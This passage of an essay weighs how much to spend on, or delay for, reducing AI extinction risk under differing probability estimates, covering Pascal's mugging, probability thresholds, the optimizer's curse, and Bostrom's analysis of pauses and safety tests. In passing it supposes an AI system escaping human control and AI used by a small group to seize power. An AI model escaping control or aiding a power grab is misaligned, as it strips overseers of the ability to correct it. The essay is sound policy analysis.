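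Someone who thinks AI poses no risk could still accept most of the package. Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 1.85% per decade, and the package breaks even if it removes about 3% of that risk. Without AI, the risk is about 0.8% per decade, and the package would have to remove about 8% of it to break even.

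### How much the money achieves

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones models the best level of spending. His standard case assumes a 1% chance of extinction in about a decade. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national income would eliminate a quarter of the total risk. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years. That figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.25%, close to the threshold in the example above.

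Jones told Gilson (2026) that even a 1% risk justifies actions that are "economically large and meaningful". But his recommended spending looks too high on his own figures. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income each year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. His model seems to compare one year of lost consumption with the risk reduction from ten years of spending. If it counted all ten years of cost, spending would be worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.5%, so someone who puts the risk at 1% would spend nothing.

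The 2.5% threshold may be too high, because Jones's pessimistic assumptions about small programmes imply that $10 billion would remove only about a hundredth of one per cent of the risk. A few good research projects might do far better, since the first money can go to the most promising work. A programme's effectiveness can therefore matter as much as the probability. Two people who agree that the risk is 1% could differ a hundredfold about how much a given programme would reduce it, and so disagree about whether to fund it.

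### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small probability by a large loss sometimes leads to absurd conclusions about what to do. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom published a version in 2009 in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. In Petra Kosonen's retelling in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth. The offer is then worth 1,000 happy days on average, far more than the money. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more days.

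Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a gain or loss can outweigh a guaranteed moderate one, if the gain or loss is large enough. Most people who hear about Pascal's mugger want to reject fanaticism, but rejecting it also has unwelcome consequences.

In one thought experiment, you are certain to get one extra year of happy life. Someone offers to multiply the prize by ten if you accept a 1% cut in your chance of winning, from 100% to 99%. You accept, and they offer the same trade again and again. Each trade looks excellent. After 2,000 of them, the prize is unimaginably large, but you have given up a sure year of life for about a 1 in 540 million chance of winning it.

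Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that there are only three ways to respond to sequences of trades like this. On a reckless theory, every trade is worth making. On a timid theory, at least one is not, even though it offers an enormous gain for a tiny increase in risk. On a non-transitive theory, each position is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of recklessness and timidity. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

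Some philosophers choose recklessness. Harris's *Summary* of one such argument compares two donations of £1,500. One buys mosquito nets and will very probably save a life. The other supports a project to simulate brains so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible but has a higher expected value. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that refusing to favor the tiny chance has severe drawbacks. One is that your choice can depend on remote events it doesn't affect. For example, if extra happy lives add less value as the total in history grows, whether you should take a gamble today could depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt.

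### Ignoring very small probabilities

A popular response to Pascal's mugging is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends doing this however much is at stake, and Nicholas Smith has defended a similar rule. Two eighteenth-century thinkers proposed specific thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason.

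| Proposed threshold | Probability | How a 0.01% estimate compares |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Equal to it |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 14 times higher |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 200 billion times higher |

Even the upper bound LeCun once gave isn't below any of these thresholds, and the reader's 0.1% is ten times the highest. An estimate of one in a million would fall below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but not Monton's.

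Buffon's threshold also supports sceptics less than it seems to. A man with a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each day has a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. He would be foolish to ignore that risk when deciding whether to make a will, even though he can sensibly ignore it when planning his afternoon.

This example points to the main objection to any threshold, that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely you describe it. Pruss (2022) imagines a lottery with a vast number of possible payoffs, each very improbable, that is clearly worth playing overall. Someone who ignored every improbable payoff would have nothing left to consider. Kosonen applies the point to catastrophes. The chance that a pandemic destroys humanity between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055 is tiny, as it is for every other hour. If a person puts the risk from AI over the next century at 10% and divides it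 evenly by the hour, each hour gets about 1 in 9 million. That is well below Condorcet's threshold, so a person who applied the threshold to each hour separately would ignore the entire 10% risk.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) argues that such rules can't escape this dependence on how we divide up the possibilities. One attempted repair is to rank all outcomes from best to worst and ignore only the extreme ends. Kosonen points out that this avoids the problem of fine descriptions, but that a person who follows it can pay for something they could have kept for free.

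A more basic difference is that the mugger has to promise something astronomical because his probability is so small, while the expected deaths from AI are in a range that governments deal with. A 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. Arguments that also count the vast populations of the far future are closer to the mugging, and Shulman and Thornley avoid them for that reason. They think such arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and that no democracy would accept this.

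### The chance that one person makes the difference

The probability of a catastrophe can be well above every threshold while the probability that a particular person prevents it is far below them. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1%, and that 10,000 people working on it could together remove a tenth of it. On average, each would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. Kosonen considers this the strongest argument that small probabilities undermine the case for reducing existential risk.

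She replies that the same reasoning fails when the right action is obvious. If a million defence crews each fired at an approaching asteroid, at a small cost and with a 1-in-100,000 chance of destroying it, the Earth would almost certainly be safe. But if every crew followed Buffon and ignored chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody would fire and the asteroid would hit. A sensible rule has to take into account what the crews can do together, and under such a rule individual crews could no longer ignore their share.

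The distinction matters less for a government, because a government can pay for all 10,000 people. An individual who puts the risk at 0.1% and is choosing a career has to decide what a 1-in-100-million chance of preventing the catastrophe is worth. With eight billion lives at stake, that chance amounts to 80 lives saved on average, which compares well with most careers. But this figure depends on the guess that the work would remove a tenth of the risk, and there is a general reason to distrust impressive results that rest on guesses.

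### Why the best-looking options disappoint

Suppose a foundation is comparing ten projects, each of which would produce $1 of benefit per dollar spent. For each project, the foundation's analysts are equally likely to estimate $0 or $2. Their estimates are right on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that at least one project gets an estimate of $2. The foundation will choose a project with that estimate and expect twice the benefit it gets.

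When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they tend to pick one they have overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, as long as they contain some error. The options with the noisiest estimates are the most likely to rank highest, so the curse is worst when people compare well-studied projects with speculative ones. Projects to prevent an AI catastrophe are among the most speculative.

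In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors should correct for this by moving each estimate towards what they would have expected before seeing it. The less reliable the estimate, the further it should move. If the prior expectation and the errors both follow a bell curve, the correction is

adjusted estimate = prior + (estimate − prior) × V / (V + E)

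where V is how much projects really vary and E is how much error the estimate contains, both measured as variances. Benefits can differ by factors of thousands, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose a typical project returns $1 per dollar, with a spread of about a factor of ten either way, and someone estimates that a new project returns $1,000. If the estimate is usually right to within a factor of two, it should fall only to about $560. If it is right to within a factor of ten, it should fall to $32, and if only to within a factor of a thousand, to $2.

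Suppose the $10 billion AI programme removes 1% of the risk. On the earlier assumptions, someone who puts the risk at 10% would calculate a return of about $117 per dollar, and someone who puts it at 0.1% would calculate about $1.17. If both calculations are uncertain by a factor of ten, the first return falls to about $11 and the second hardly changes. The hundredfold disagreement about the risk then becomes a tenfold disagreement about the return, and both people would still fund the programme.

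Karnofsky's correction depends heavily on the prior, though, and a sceptic might think that most attempts to prevent unprecedented disasters achieve very little. If a typical project returns 10 cents per dollar, the two adjusted figures become about $3.40 and 34 cents, and only the person with the 10% estimate should pay.

Shrinking the estimated value of a programme to reduce risk doesn't conflict with raising a very low estimate of that risk to allow for model error. A person can reasonably think that the danger is greater than their favourite argument implies and that a particular plan will reduce it less than its supporters hope. Sceptics should also shrink their own estimates of how much AI will benefit economic growth or medicine, which are just as speculative.

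### What precautions cost

Precautions can also deprive people of benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, quotes McGinnis's view that the benefits of AI are certain, whereas "there is no consensus that we face existential risks". It responds by distinguishing cost-benefit analysis from cost-effectiveness, which means achieving a given level of safety at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends only the second when a catastrophe is possible. But this leaves open what level of safety to aim for, and someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% will want less safety than someone who estimates it at 10%.

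How much risk the benefits justify depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what chance of immediate extinction a society should accept in exchange for AI that makes consumption grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, the answer is 45%. With a somewhat higher aversion to risk, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, it is 0.28%. If extra consumption quickly stops mattering, it is about 0.001%. The reader who estimates the risk at 0.1% would therefore go ahead in the first two cases and refuse in the third, where even 0.01% is too high. The highest answer is about 40,000 times the lowest, a wider gap than the one between Hubinger's and LeCun's estimates.

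Longer life may be a bigger benefit than money. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. If their yearly risk of death fell permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. Counting only expected years of life, they would gain from launching superintelligence at any extinction risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

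The 97% figure shows the weakness of counting only expected years. Bostrom notes that the risk could also be the expected share of people who die, so the same simple model would justify a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years each. His later models give less weight to each additional year, which favors more caution, but they still leave out future generations. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström finds such a case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

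A sceptic can use Bostrom's daily death toll to judge how long a delay is worth accepting. Removing a 0.1% risk of extinction would save 8 million lives on average, which is how many people die in 47 days. If superintelligence would stop nearly all deaths, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject a delay of more than about seven weeks, even if the delay made AI perfectly safe. Someone who puts it at 10% could accept almost 13 years. This calculation gives the deaths of a child and a 95-year-old equal weight and ignores everyone not yet born. Adjusting for age or counting future people would allow a longer delay.

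However, this test doesn't work for someone whose estimate is low because they expect AI to remain an ordinary tool. Such a tool won't cure ageing, so delaying it won't lead to 170,000 deaths a day. Suppose the reader reached 0.1% by giving superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving and a 1% chance of killing everyone if it does. Delay leads to those deaths only if superintelligence is coming, and in that case the risk is 1%, which would justify waiting about 470 days.

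Precautions can also create new dangers. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause on AI development could backfire:

- Research could move to covert projects or to less careful countries.
- An exemption for national security could push AI into military hands, with less public oversight and a greater risk that a small group uses it to seize power.
- The machinery needed to enforce a worldwide ban could itself become totalitarian.
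- Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced more suddenly once it ended.

Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the existential risk from AI but creates a 0.05% chance of a permanent global tyranny, which would also be an existential catastrophe. For someone who puts the risk from AI at 10%, the measure removes a full percentage point and is clearly worthwhile. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, the measure removes 0.01 points and adds 0.05, so it raises the total risk and isn't worth adopting even if it is free. The two effects cancel out at an estimate of 0.5%. The 0.05% is invented, and a sceptic who relies on such a figure should justify it as they ask others to justify P(doom). But if the measure carries any existential risk of its own, it does more harm than good when the risk from AI is low enough.

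### What people at 0.1% and 10% could both accept

Under the first example's assumptions, a measure that removes a tenth of the extinction risk is worth $117 billion to an American who puts that risk at 0.1% and $11.7 trillion to one who puts it at 10%. Both should support the measure if it costs less than $117 billion and reject it if it costs more than $11.7 trillion. Arguing about the probability can change the decision only when the cost falls between those figures, as it does for most of the drastic proposals.

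Some measures are worth their cost whatever the risk from AI. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If so, lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. Better vaccines and earlier detection would also help against a virus designed with AI. They would help much less against an AI system that had escaped human control, so the person whose estimate is 10% would want further measures as well.

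Safety tests are a more promising compromise. Bostrom models tests that show whether a system is dangerous before its developers launch it. In his model, the best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and delay if they don't, rather than fix a date in advance. Sceptics and worried people can both support this rule, because each group expects the test results to confirm its view.

They might stop agreeing if the system failed the test. Suppose a dangerous system fails 80% of the time and a safe one fails 5% of the time.

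| Credence that the system would cause a catastrophe | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| Worried person | 10% | 2.3% | 64% |

After a failed test, the worried person thinks the system is probably deadly, while the sceptic is still more than 98% sure that it was a false alarm. The sceptic might accept a few months of further checks, but not an indefinite ban. After a passed test, the worried person still puts the risk at 2.3%, which is more than many sceptics would tolerate if they believed it. A rule agreed in advance would help only if both sides had also agreed on what should follow a failure, and if the developers were willing to obey the rule. For Bostrom, the value of testing depends on that willingness.

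The same split appears over pauses. Bostrom would have developers move quickly until they can build very capable AI, then consider a brief pause before fully deploying it, when they have a real system to study. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead over competitors for this pause, because the pause requires no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. He estimates such leads at a few months, close to the seven weeks that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% might tolerate. Someone who puts it at 10% could justify a pause of years, but that would require governments to stop the other companies too, and probably other countries, and the risks from enforcement would then become serious.
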